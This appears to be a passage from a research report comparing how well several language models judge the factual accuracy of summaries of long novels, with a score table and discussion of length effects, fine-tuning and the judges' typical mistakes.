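| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

*LongNovel* describes a general decline with length, but DeepSeek's score rose slightly. Even DeepSeek misjudged about one summary in six. GPT-5.2's drop at 100,000 tokens could be due to chance, since there are only 100 summaries of that length and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.82.

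Llama scored worse than guessing because it often gave no verdict. It repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead, and the researchers counted these responses as wrong. At 16,000 tokens, where it usually gave a verdict, it was barely better than guessing. Both April papers used this model as a judge, so a stronger judge might have agreed more closely with the human ratings of GovReport.

MiniCheck's scores were among the most stable when Mujahid and colleagues reworded summaries, but here they were no better than guessing, even on the shortest extracts. Stability doesn't show that a metric is accurate, since one that gave every summary the same score would pass any rewording test.

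Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.48 to 0.76, although its training examples were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. But the training and test errors came from the same procedures, so the model may partly have learned to recognise how the planted mistakes were written. When trained only on the summaries with natural errors, it scored 0.71 at 100,000 tokens but only 0.58 at 16,000.

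The judges' explanations show that they sometimes reported an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence. At other times they failed to connect a series of actions in the novel with the general statement summarising them, or rejected a correct sentence because its wording differed from the text.
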